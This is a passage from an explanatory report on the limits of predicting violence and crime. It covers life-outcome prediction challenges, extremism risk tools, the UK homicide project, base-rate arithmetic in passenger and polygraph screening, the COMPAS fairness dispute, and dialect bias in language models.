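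The measure of accuracy was *R²*, which is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect model. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A model with an *R²* of 0.2 has a typical error only about 11% smaller than guessing the average would give, and a model with an *R²* of 0.05 has one 2.5% smaller.

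The complex models could use thousands of variables, but they predicted only slightly better than a simple model with four. Three of these described the mother at the child's birth (her ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was usually an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. The teams tended to be wrong about the same families, especially those where something unusual had happened, such as an eviction.

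The challenge undermines the assumption that a detailed file and a powerful algorithm must produce an accurate forecast, and Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to compare any complex model with a simple one before using it. The challenge does not prove that crime cannot be predicted. None of the six outcomes was a crime, and an arrest record may predict another arrest better than a childhood survey predicts a lost job. Saunders and colleagues describe the accuracy of existing reoffending scores as moderate.

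Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, extended the test to 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. Some of the most predictable outcomes were physical, such as height and weight, but a model using only a child's sex and height at age nine predicted height at 15 almost as well as the best complex model.

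### Whether newer models do better

A Dutch competition in 2024 included some recent methods that were missing from those 484 tests. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*, asked 147 researchers to predict who would have a child within three years. Some of them could train their models on government records of about four million people. A *transformer* (the type of neural network behind modern language models) trained on people's life histories scored an F1 of 0.57, and so did a language model adapted to the task. An older method based on decision trees won with 0.59. It found 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of its positive predictions were correct.

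A much smaller survey gave better results, with a top score of 0.76, largely because it included a question about whether people intended to have children. A simple model using only that question scored 0.64, and only 38% of the submitted models scored higher. Intentions can therefore be very useful for prediction when people state them honestly, but people planning an attack are unlikely to do so.

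Chance also limits how accurate any forecast can be. Two couples who are both trying for a baby may conceive years apart. Sivak and colleagues simulated this and estimated that even a model given all the relevant facts would score between 0.86 and 0.96. Better data or methods could therefore still improve on 0.76. Violence also depends on chance events, such as whether two rivals happen to meet, but nobody can yet calculate a comparable limit for predicting it.

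Language models have produced more encouraging results. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes an existing language model trained further on life histories written as text, which reduces the need for millions of records. The model can generate a person's likely next events, but identifying the few people who will commit a rare act is a different task. Cantrell and colleagues call it an open question whether the newest models would do better than those in the Dutch competition. But *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) argues that many life outcomes should be expected to remain unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

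### Terrorism and violent extremism

Terrorist attacks are much rarer than births or shootings, so there are far fewer cases to learn from. Specialists who assess extremists therefore mostly use *structured professional judgement* instead of a formula. A trained assessor works through a fixed list of factors, records the evidence for each, and makes an overall judgement.

Well-known tools of this kind include VERA-2R, ERG22+ and TRAP-18. Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use ERG22+, whose 22 factors cover a person's engagement with a cause, intent to cause harm and capability to do so. TRAP-18 is meant for people who might attack alone. Some of its 18 items concern warning behaviour, such as telling a friend about a planned attack.

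These tools address intent more directly than Chicago's score did, because assessors use them to look for evidence of it. An assessor can also consider context, such as whether a violent remark was a joke. But the judgement is only as reliable as the evidence and the choice of factors, and that choice is based largely on small numbers of convicted extremists and known attackers.

Most validation studies have been retrospective, checking whether different assessors agree or whether the factors were present in past cases. Showing that a tool predicts violence would require assessing many people and following them for years to see who attacks. Very few would attack, and the authorities would try to stop anyone who seemed dangerous. If a person rated as high-risk never attacks, the rating may have been wrong or the intervention may have worked.

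A model that fits past attackers well can still misclassify many other people. Suppose researchers study 50 attackers and find that 40 of them (80%) were socially isolated and had a grievance. If 2% of adults in a country of 50 million adults are also isolated and aggrieved, a million people fit the same description, and nearly all of them will never attack anyone. Researchers cannot discover this by studying only attackers, because they leave out non-attackers with the same traits.

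Adding more traits to narrow the description doesn't reliably solve the problem, because with only 50 attackers, some traits will be common among them by chance. If researchers test 200 irrelevant traits at the usual 5% significance level, they can expect about ten to look important. A model that combines those ten might describe the 50 attackers precisely but not help identify future attackers.

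The choice of comparison group also affects what a model learns, as it does in tests for membership of an armed group. If researchers compare attackers with the general public instead of with non-violent people who share their beliefs, the model may learn to recognise only extreme beliefs.

Officials are also interested in people who are fixated on violence, whether or not they support any movement. The British Government Office for Science's *Current evidence around the cause of violence-fixated individuals* (2026), meeting notes published in September, covers how to identify such people and whether ways to intervene have been robustly evaluated.

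### Britain's homicide project

The British government has investigated whether it can predict murder from official records. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* describes documents that the civil liberties group obtained through freedom of information requests. The Homicide Prediction Project began in January 2023 and involved the Ministry of Justice, the Home Office and two police forces. One of the forces, Greater Manchester Police, shared data on 100,000 to 500,000 people.

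The ministry told Statewatch that the study was meant to "review offender characteristics that increase the risk of committing homicide", Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews in April. After the project became public, a spokesperson said it was only research and used data on convicted offenders to understand which people on probation might commit serious violence. The ministry would publish a report "in due course", according to ZME Science's *UK is testing a murder prediction tool and its seriously alarming*.

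The documents suggest a broader project. They mention "future operationalisation", meaning practical use, and Statewatch says the Manchester data included victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects. The data also covered mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability, which the ministry expected to have "significant predictive power". If such a model came into use, contact with the police during a mental health crisis could raise a person's predicted risk of committing murder. As in Chicago, people known to the police because they needed protection could be treated as threats.

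Neither the ministry's statement nor Statewatch's account gives a figure for the model's accuracy. Even a group at very high risk may contain few murderers, which would be a problem for any such model. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a "very high risk" person for homicide might have a 1% risk per year. The project has since been renamed "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment", according to Computing's *Government's 'murder prediction' tool is based on 'racist' data*.

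Britain already uses other scores routinely. The Offender Assessment System, in use since 2001, includes predictions of reoffending. Statewatch's *UK over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* reports that prison and probation services apply it to more than 1,300 people a day, and that the government planned to replace it with a digital tool in 2026. The predictions inform decisions about sentencing, choice of prison and release. Some prisoners told Statewatch that they had been unable to correct false information in their records.

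In July 2025, the Ministry of Justice announced an AI action plan that included a tool to predict violence in prisons, using factors such as a prisoner's age and previous violence in custody. This is a narrower task than predicting murder, and prison staff can check the forecasts more quickly because they record many of the incidents. However, they may notice more violence among prisoners they are already watching.

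Police are testing similar methods to identify people who may commit violence against women and girls. The College of Policing's *Testing the use of advanced data analytics on large-scale police data*, on the college's website in July 2026, describes a 12-month project to identify high-risk perpetrators. The researchers plan to compare AI models with the existing approach, check how well they perform for different groups and look for biased language in police records. Chicago's police gave commanders their first list without a comparable test of whether it improved on existing practice.

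### Ranking people for help

The best argument for person-based scores is that they can help a city decide whom to offer support when it cannot support everyone. Saunders and colleagues point out that false positives matter less when the response is cheap and harmless, but can become "a huge problem" when the response is invasive. Missing someone may also mean losing a chance to prevent a shooting.

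Suppose Chicago had 426 places on a voluntary programme offering counselling, job training or help with moving house. Based on the table above, if the city filled them at random with people who had an arrest record but no link to a homicide victim, it would have only about a one-in-eight chance of including anyone who was about to be murdered. The list included three such people. The other 423 may not have needed the help to stay alive, but they could still have benefited from it, and anyone could have refused it.

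The same ranking would be a poor reason to detain anyone. Detention would harm hundreds of people who were not going to shoot anybody, and they could not refuse it. Some scholars argue that wrongly treating someone as a future offender is likely to do less harm than missing a real one. That may be true if the person is offered counselling, but it is much harder to defend if they are detained.

Chicago's Custom Notification Program mixed help with the threat of punishment. It used the scores, among other information, to choose people for visits from officers and outreach workers, who put them in touch with social services. But people who had been visited could face harsher charges if police arrested them again, so residents would have had good reason to distrust the offer of help.

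A voluntary programme would therefore work better if the people running it kept the scores away from police and prosecutors. They would also need to test whether the help reduces violence, since it could fail to do so even if the ranking is accurate. If more people qualified than the programme could take, the city could assign places by lottery and compare outcomes between those who got a place and those who did not.

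## How rare targets turn accurate tests into mostly false alarms

Three of the 426 people on Chicago's first list were later murdered, and the share of airline passengers who are planning an attack is much smaller than that. When a target is this rare, a test that classifies 99% of people correctly can still be wrong about 99% of the people it flags.

Suppose a government screens 1,000,000 travellers, 100 of whom are planning an attack. Its test flags 90% of the attackers (the sensitivity) and 1% of everyone else (the false positive rate). No lie detector has performed this well in realistic trials.

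| | Attackers | Other travellers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged travellers are attackers, so precision is 0.9%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, with flagged attackers and flagged innocent travellers added together in the denominator:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

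= (0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) = 0.0089

The flag is informative, since a flagged traveller is 89 times as likely to be an attacker as a traveller picked at random. But attackers are so rare that the probability is still small. The same test would work very well for finding something common.

| Targets per million people | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
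| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

Even catching every attacker (a sensitivity of 100%) would raise precision only to 1.0%, because the innocent travellers flagged would still far outnumber the attackers. For half of the flags to be correct, the test could flag only 90 innocent people, a false positive rate of 0.009%, or about one in 11,000.

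Showing that a test is this good takes a far larger trial than the one iBorderCtrl's developers ran, which tried their lie detector on nine truthful strangers. A developer would need to test about 33,000 innocent people without a false alarm to claim, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate was below 0.009%.

### Adding another test

One remedy is to test the 10,089 flagged travellers again. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, it will flag 81 of the 90 attackers and about 100 of the 9,999 innocent travellers, raising precision from 0.9% to 45%. A third independent test would leave 73 attackers and one innocent person, but the three tests together would have missed 27 attackers.

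Independence here means that an innocent person who fails one test is no more likely than any other innocent person to fail the next. If both tests err on exactly the same people, the second test leaves the same 90 attackers and 9,999 innocent travellers flagged. Partial overlap also removes most of the benefit. If the second test wrongly flags 30% of the innocent people who failed the first, about 3,000 of them remain flagged along with 81 attackers, and precision is 2.6%.

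Signals taken from one person's data are rarely independent, because a single innocent cause can produce several of them. A nervous flyer may have a fast pulse, sweaty hands and a strained voice. A journalist who covers an armed group may follow its members' accounts, quote its statements, phone its supporters and travel to the region where it fights. A program that counted these four signals as independent evidence would rate the journalist as almost certainly a supporter, even though her job explains all of them.

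Mistakes in the data spread in a similar way. If officials mistake somebody else's social media account for a visa applicant's, every program that reads the account will be wrong about the applicant. Two programs trained on the same labels may also share the annotators' errors. Tests are most likely to be independent when they use different kinds of evidence, as when a luggage search follows a suspicious booking.

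### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council applied this arithmetic to the polygraph in its 2003 report. It considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index (AUC) of 0.90, which is higher than the research supports. It calculated the results at two thresholds.

| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
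|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the stricter threshold, the polygraph classifies 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. The looser threshold flags 1,606 people, and investigators would have to find the eight spies among them.

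The council concluded that if agencies use polygraph screening at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason for a detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against an employee. It thought screening might still deter spies or prompt confessions, but these benefits depend on people believing in the polygraph, whether or not it is accurate. The council also saw good theoretical reasons to combine the polygraph with other screening techniques, but found no serious studies of such combinations.

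### Matching people on many attributes

Modern systems can compare people on thousands of details at once, but even requiring many matches may not eliminate coincidences. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows why, using a hypothetical system that checks 1,000 attributes, such as whether someone has visited a particular place or made a particular kind of payment. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, and the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches.

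The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is 0.005¹⁵, or about 3 in 10³⁵. But the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000 attributes, and there are an enormous number of such combinations. An innocent person matches five attributes on average (1,000 × 0.005). The number of matches approximately follows a *Poisson distribution*, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events, which gives a 0.0226% chance of 15 or more. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would flag about 226.

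Pollanen then supposes that the system keeps adding attributes while the threshold stays at 15. His formula gives the following results.

| Attributes checked | Average matches per innocent person | Innocent people flagged per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 226 |
| 1,500 | 7.5 | about 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 10 | about 83,000 |
| 3,000 | 15 | about 534,000 |

A system that works acceptably at first can become useless within a few years simply because the agency has collected more data. Pollanen gives the example of a border system that starts with 100 attributes, each with a 1% chance of an innocent match, and flags people with five matches. If the number of attributes grows by 50% a year, the average innocent traveller will have five matches after four years.

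The mathematics is sound for a fixed threshold, but an agency can raise the threshold. With 2,000 attributes and a threshold of 24, the system would flag only about 120 innocent people per million, fewer than it did at the start. The share of targets it catches would also rise, from about 90% to over 99%, if targets match an average of 20 attributes out of 1,000 and 40 out of 2,000. More data can therefore improve screening if the new attributes distinguish targets from other people. Pollanen writes in the abstract that no threshold can prevent failure beyond a critical scale, but concedes later in the paper that precision approaches 100% as the threshold rises, although the system then flags hardly anyone.

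His standard of failure is also severe, because he calls a system unreliable once it is likely to flag even one innocent person in the whole population. His original system does quite well on precision, the measure used for the travellers. If it caught 90 of 100 targets and wrongly flagged 226 people, its precision would be 28%.

Correlation between attributes is the more serious threat to such a system, because the figure of 226 assumes that matches are independent. Suppose that they come in bundles of five, because someone who works near one suspicious address also shops, parks, eats and catches the bus near others. An innocent person would still have five matches on average, but would need only three bundles to reach 15. About 8% of innocent people would reach that number, or 80,000 per million. Pollanen estimates that a year of daily observations may contain only about six independent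 ones if a person's habits persist for around a month. He describes this estimate as heuristic, but persistent habits certainly reduce the number of independent observations.

If each person's own risk stays the same, dependence between different people, such as those at the same large gathering, doesn't change the expected number of false alerts. It bunches them together, which makes it more likely that there will be none at all. Pollanen's conclusion that such dependence would also make a false alert more likely therefore doesn't follow. He has not tested the model on a working surveillance system, because the data are usually secret, and the 0.5% match rate is an illustration.

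His comparison with DNA shows that searching for a rare target can work. A standard DNA profile matches an unrelated person about once in a trillion comparisons, so a search of a million profiles will almost never produce a coincidental match. The search works because the false positive rate is far lower than the base rate. No signal that researchers have measured in faces, voices or posts has a false positive rate nearly that low.

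### Screening air passengers in Europe

The European Union screens passengers on all flights into and out of the EU. Airlines send each booking, called a *passenger name record* or PNR, to a national unit one or two days before departure. Software compares it with police databases and with *pre-determined criteria*, which are combinations of risk indicators. Indicators cited in a European Commission review (2020) include paying in cash, carrying luggage that doesn't suit the length of the trip, and taking a route that is longer and more expensive than usual. Staff must check every match by hand before passing it to the police or another authority.

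The Commission published the share of passengers at each stage, which works out as follows.

| Year | Flagged by software, per million passengers | Passed on after human review | Flags that reviewers dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,500 | 400 | 84% |
| 2019 | 5,900 | 1,100 | 81% |

In June 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) ruled on whether this system was compatible with fundamental rights. It noted that human review had found at least five out of six automated matches to be wrong. That proportion is correct for 2018 and slightly too high for 2019.

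These figures also don't show that the remaining matches were right. The Commission says that human review eliminates false positives, such as a passenger who shares a name with someone on a watch list. A reviewer can often settle that case by comparing dates of birth. But EDRi (2020), a network of digital rights groups, objected that an innocent person with an unusual travel pattern can still be flagged after review. The Commission's statement is true only if every decision by a reviewer is counted as correct. Precision in 2019 was therefore at most 19%, and nobody has published the true figure.

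German data partly show what happens next. In 2024 the authorities processed the records of about 153 million passengers, according to the Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025*, a parliamentary paper. Comparison with databases produced 207,409 matches, of which about 90,000 survived review. heise online's *BKA*, a news report on these checks, lists 1,525 arrests, 397 refusals of entry and several thousand cases in which police wanted to observe somebody or find out where they lived. The government had not evaluated what followed another 67,059 matches, which came from searches for objects. The arrests show that the system can identify people the police already want, which is much easier than recognising a stranger's intentions from a booking.

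The court upheld the system but interpreted the law narrowly. Because the criteria must be pre-determined, it ruled out self-learning software that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may be unable to challenge the result in court. The criteria must target people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious crime, and must take account of circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt. The authorities must review the criteria regularly to reduce false positives.

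The court also required that human reviewers have clear and objective rules and pass on a match only if it raises a reasonable suspicion. Authorities may not rely on automated processing alone to make a decision that significantly harms someone, and if the software and the reviewer disagree, the reviewer's conclusion should prevail. The court said that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on this review working properly.

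*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) criticises the court for relying on reviewers without addressing the base-rate problem. The criticism is fair, although the court did acknowledge the high error rate. A reviewer is in effect another test, and helps most when they have evidence the software lacked. For example, a passport number can clear a man who shares a fugitive's name. But a reviewer who sees only the odd route that triggered the flag has little basis for telling a drug courier from someone who stopped to visit a cousin.

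### How many false alarms people accept

Wernick and colleagues also surveyed 1,550 Finnish adults in April 2023. Each respondent read about a group of 200 passengers, some of whom a computer had flagged and police had then checked. The number of false alarms varied at random from 1 to 30. Respondents said whether they would prioritise catching criminals, even if that meant more false alarms, or protecting innocent passengers' privacy. The researchers estimated from the answers that people would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers (12.9%) and 22 per 200 ferry passengers (11.1%).

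That is more than 20 times the share of passengers whom European systems flagged in 2019. But the estimate for air travel is close to the highest number shown to any respondent, and Finns have unusually high trust in their police. Respondents may also have assumed that false alarms happen to other people. The number of real criminals in the story, which ranged from none to four, made no detectable difference to their answers. This suggests that they were not weighing false alarms against criminals caught, the balance that precision measures.

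The story also described a mild consequence, in which police looked at an innocent person's data and cleared them, so it does not show how many innocent people Finns would be willing to see detained.

### Matching the error rate to the consequence

A simple calculation shows how much the consequence matters. Let p be the probability that a flagged person is a real target, B the harm prevented by acting against a real target, and C the harm done by acting against an innocent person. Acting does more good than harm on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that p must exceed

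C / (B + C)

Suppose that briefly questioning an innocent traveller does one unit of harm, wrongly refusing a visa does 200, and wrongly detaining someone does 9,000. Suppose also that acting against an attacker prevents 1,000 units of harm. These values are invented, and readers can substitute their own. The last column applies the thresholds to the million travellers, assuming that the test still catches 90 attackers.

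| Consequence | Harm to an innocent person | Precision needed | Highest tolerable false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second look | 1 | 0.1% | 9% |
| Visa refusal | 200 | 17% | 0.045% |
| Detention | 9,000 | 90% | 0.001% |

The original test, with a precision of 0.9%, would justify a second look but not a visa refusal or detention. Two independent tests used together, with a precision of 45%, would justify refusing a visa. Detention would require a false positive rate about 1,000 times lower than the original test's.

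The formula is more useful for ruling sanctions out than for justifying them, because it favours screening too much in one respect: a large enough benefit to the public can outweigh any harm to an innocent person. If B were a million units, the formula would justify detaining people who had less than a 1% chance of being attackers. Many legal systems do not allow that trade, and require evidence against the particular person however serious the threat.

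### Does screening only narrow the search?

Defenders of screening can argue, as the Department of Homeland Security did about SPOT, that officers use a flag only to decide where to look. By that standard, the test performed well, because it narrowed a million travellers to 10,089 and still included 90 of the 100 attackers.

Though incomplete, this point is correct, because even a test with a precision below 1% can save a lot of work. If a second look takes 13 minutes, as referrals did at American airports, officers would spend about 24 hours on these checks for each attacker they examined, compared with about 2,200 hours if they chose travellers at random.

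But narrowing a search helps only if the next step can tell targets from innocent people. The National Research Council pointed out that doctors who screen for rare conditions usually have a more accurate test to follow up a positive result, and that no such test exists for the polygraph. Customs officers, like doctors, have a reliable follow-up, because they can search a passenger's bags. The European Commission describes a passenger whose booking matched criteria based on earlier smugglers, and who was carrying four kilograms of heroin. If a search had found only clothes, the officers could have let the passenger go.

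An officer who suspects hostile intent or disloyalty cannot settle the question with a search, as a baggage screener can by opening the bag. A search that finds nothing does little to clear the traveller, because a careful attacker would also leave nothing to find. The suspicion may then stay on file, and the next official may count it as new evidence even though it comes from the same booking.

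## Unequal error rates between groups

A test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent travellers may have a higher error rate for some groups than for others. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of the majority and 10.5% of a minority that makes up 5% of travellers, the overall rate is still 1%, but an innocent member of the minority is 21 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of the majority.

Error rates can differ between groups because the groups produce different signals. Non-native English speakers, for example, tend to write more predictably, and early AI-text detectors treated this as a sign of machine writing. The gap can also come from labels that record how officials treat people. In Oakland, a model trained on drug arrests would mostly predict where police make arrests rather than where people use drugs. Some groups may also hardly appear in the training data. African American English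 makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026).

The right remedy for unequal error rates depends on their cause. More text in African American English might help a language model, but more of Oakland's arrest records would only teach a model the same pattern more precisely. A gap alone, such as AFFDEX's lower accuracy on women's faces, isn't enough to identify the cause.

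### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about unequal errors is about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with their records over the next two years. The journalists counted a score of 5 or more as higher-risk and a new arrest as reoffending.

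| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of all defendants who were rearrested | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51% | 966 of 2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate: share of those not rearrested whom COMPAS rated higher-risk | 805 of 1,795 = 45% | 349 of 1,488 = 23% |
| Sensitivity: share of those rearrested whom COMPAS rated higher-risk | 1,369 of 1,901 = 72% | 505 of 966 = 52% |
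| Precision: share of those rated higher-risk who were rearrested | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63% | 505 of 854 = 59% |

Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. The company argued that a higher-risk score meant about the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants who received one were rearrested (63% and 59%). Other researchers confirmed that the scores were well calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates.

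ProPublica and the company calculated their figures from the same table. ProPublica calculated the share of people not rearrested who had received a higher-risk score, while the company calculated the share of people with a higher-risk score who were rearrested. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important data-processing problem in the two-year samples.

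For *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) paid 400 people online to read short descriptions of Broward defendants and predict who would reoffend. The participants had little or no expertise in criminal justice, but they were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A simple model that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS and, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, had almost identical bias. So a tool can produce the gap that ProPublica found without using secret or racially loaded questions.

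The company equivant replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that Dressel and Farid were wrong to say COMPAS uses 137 inputs, because most of these concern a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score. This corrects the description of the tool but does not change its accuracy.

The comparison with untrained people is less robust. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with nearly the same result, but algorithms did better than people in three other datasets. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each prediction whether it was right, and judges seldom get such feedback. Participants without feedback ranked the defendants in one dataset by risk, and the riskier half included 58% of those who returned to prison, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The riskier half according to an established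 tool, the LSI-R, included 74%.

### Why the error rates had to differ

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that no tool could have satisfied both ProPublica and the company on these data. Suppose two groups have different rearrest rates, and a test has a sensitivity of 60% and a precision of 60% in both. The false positive rate will then be higher in the group with the higher rearrest rate.

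| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will be rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags (60% of them) | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong flags (40% of all flags) | 200 | 80 |
| People who will not be rearrested | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 80 of 800 = 10% |

Group A has more people to catch, so the test makes more correct flags there. Equal precision then requires more wrong flags too, and these fall on a smaller number of innocent people. Chouldechova's equation states the relationship in general:

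false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × sensitivity

If precision and sensitivity are equal in both groups but base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ. In Broward County, COMPAS had a precision of 61% and a sensitivity of 63% across all defendants. If it had achieved those figures for both Black and white defendants, its false positive rates would have been about 42% and 26%. The actual rates were further apart, at 45% and 23%, mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of rearrested Black defendants than of rearrested white defendants.

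Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, without any threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

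All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. The core of the proof is short. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of those who will reoffend and y the average score of those who will not. The group's overall average score is p × x + (1 − p) × y, and calibration requires this to equal p. Rearranging gives

p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is too, so p must also be the same. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions cannot all hold even approximately unless the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

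Anyone who uses risk scores on groups with different base rates therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters most. Precision is useful to a judge who wants to know what a high score means. The false positive rate matters more to defendants who would not have been rearrested, because it is their chance of a bad score. If Broward County had jailed everyone with a higher-risk score and released everyone else, Black defendants in this group would have been 1.9 times as likely to go to jail as white ones. If a high score led to an offer of counselling, people might worry more about unequal sensitivity, because white defendants who needed help would miss out more often.

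But not every gap is unavoidable. A more accurate test makes the unavoidable part smaller. With 90% precision and sensitivity in the example above, the false positive rates would be 10% and 2.5% instead of 40% and 10%. Some of COMPAS's gap may also have had causes other than the overall base rates. Chouldechova compared defendants who were not rearrested and adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge. The odds of a higher-risk score were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants. That estimate assumes age affects the odds in a simple, steady way, so part of the remaining difference may reflect how COMPAS actually uses age.

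### When the label is an arrest

The theorems take base rates as given. In Broward County, these were rates of rearrest, which leave out the many people who commit crimes and are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

Suppose that 400 out of 1,000 released defendants reoffend in each of two districts. Police patrol district A heavily and arrest 300 of its 400 reoffenders, but they arrest only 200 in district B. Nobody is arrested by mistake. A score that gives everyone in A a 30% risk and everyone in B a 20% risk would be perfectly calibrated to arrests, so an audit against arrest records would not reveal that the true risk is 40% in both districts.

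Unequal errors are sometimes defended as unavoidable when base rates differ, but biased labels also weaken that defence, because here policing created the whole difference in base rates. Biased labels distort the measured error rates too, since the audit counts a defendant in B as a false positive if he receives a high score, reoffends and escapes arrest. Where the scores also influence patrols, the feedback loops described earlier can widen the difference in base rates.

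Nobody can tell from the Broward data how much of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects offending and how much reflects policing. The company's finding of equal precision therefore applies to future arrests, and would apply to future crimes only if police caught Black and white offenders at similar rates and seldom arrested innocent people.

### Dialect in language models

A language model can respond to a writer's background even when the text doesn't state it. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested this with a *matched guise* experiment, which presents the same message in two varieties of a language. They gave models pairs of tweets in African American English and Standard American English, then measured how strongly the models associated each writer with various adjectives.

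*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports that most models linked African American English to traits more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in people since the 1930s. The models were comparatively favourable towards African Americans when a prompt mentioned race openly. Training with human feedback, which developers use to make chatbots more acceptable, widened the gap between the models' responses to open mentions of race and their responses to dialect.

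Later models still show the problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 35 short texts written in both dialects. All 19 were more likely to call a message angry when it was in African American English, by 15 percentage points on average, and 18 were more likely to call it toxic. With only 20 pairs of messages in that test, the difference in anger was statistically significant for just nine models, but the agreement in direction is hard to dismiss. A threat detector that relied on such judgements would flag some people partly because of their dialect.

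The models were also 31 points less likely to call a writer hireable when the text was in African American English. But when Törnberg changed only the first name in a text, all 19 models slightly favoured people with Black names over people with white names. He suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that is easiest to check for. An audit that only swapped names would have missed the bias against the dialect.

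The size of the effect depends on the task. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate tweets on traits such as intelligence and aggression. The gaps between dialects grew when a model saw both versions of a tweet together, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3, though other versions of Llama did not consistently show this. Agencies that rank people against each other may therefore get more biased results than tests on single texts suggest. The problem extends beyond English and beyond race. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found bias against dialect speakers in every model they tested, which grew when the prompt named the dialect.

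Other results are weaker. Abdullah and Orji tested ten models on African American English and two Nigerian varieties. The average effects were only modestly larger than the effect of a trivial change, such as whether someone likes red or blue. The models associated Nigerian Pidgin more strongly with both "loud" and "quiet", which doesn't form a coherent stereotype. Most strikingly, they were more than twice as likely to associate a neighbour who used Pidgin with the word "foreign", although a language model had written the Pidgin sentences.

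For *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had 1,000 consumer complaints rewritten in styles typical of different ages, places, levels of education and social classes, then asked three AI systems what remedy each complaint deserved. The share of complaints awarded money differed between groups by at most half a percentage point, and changes to the facts mattered at least 49 times as much as changes in style. But two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3% of the time, so a person could be denied money because of their wording even where groups fare almost equally. Priest did not test racial dialects, so his small gaps do not contradict Törnberg's larger ones.

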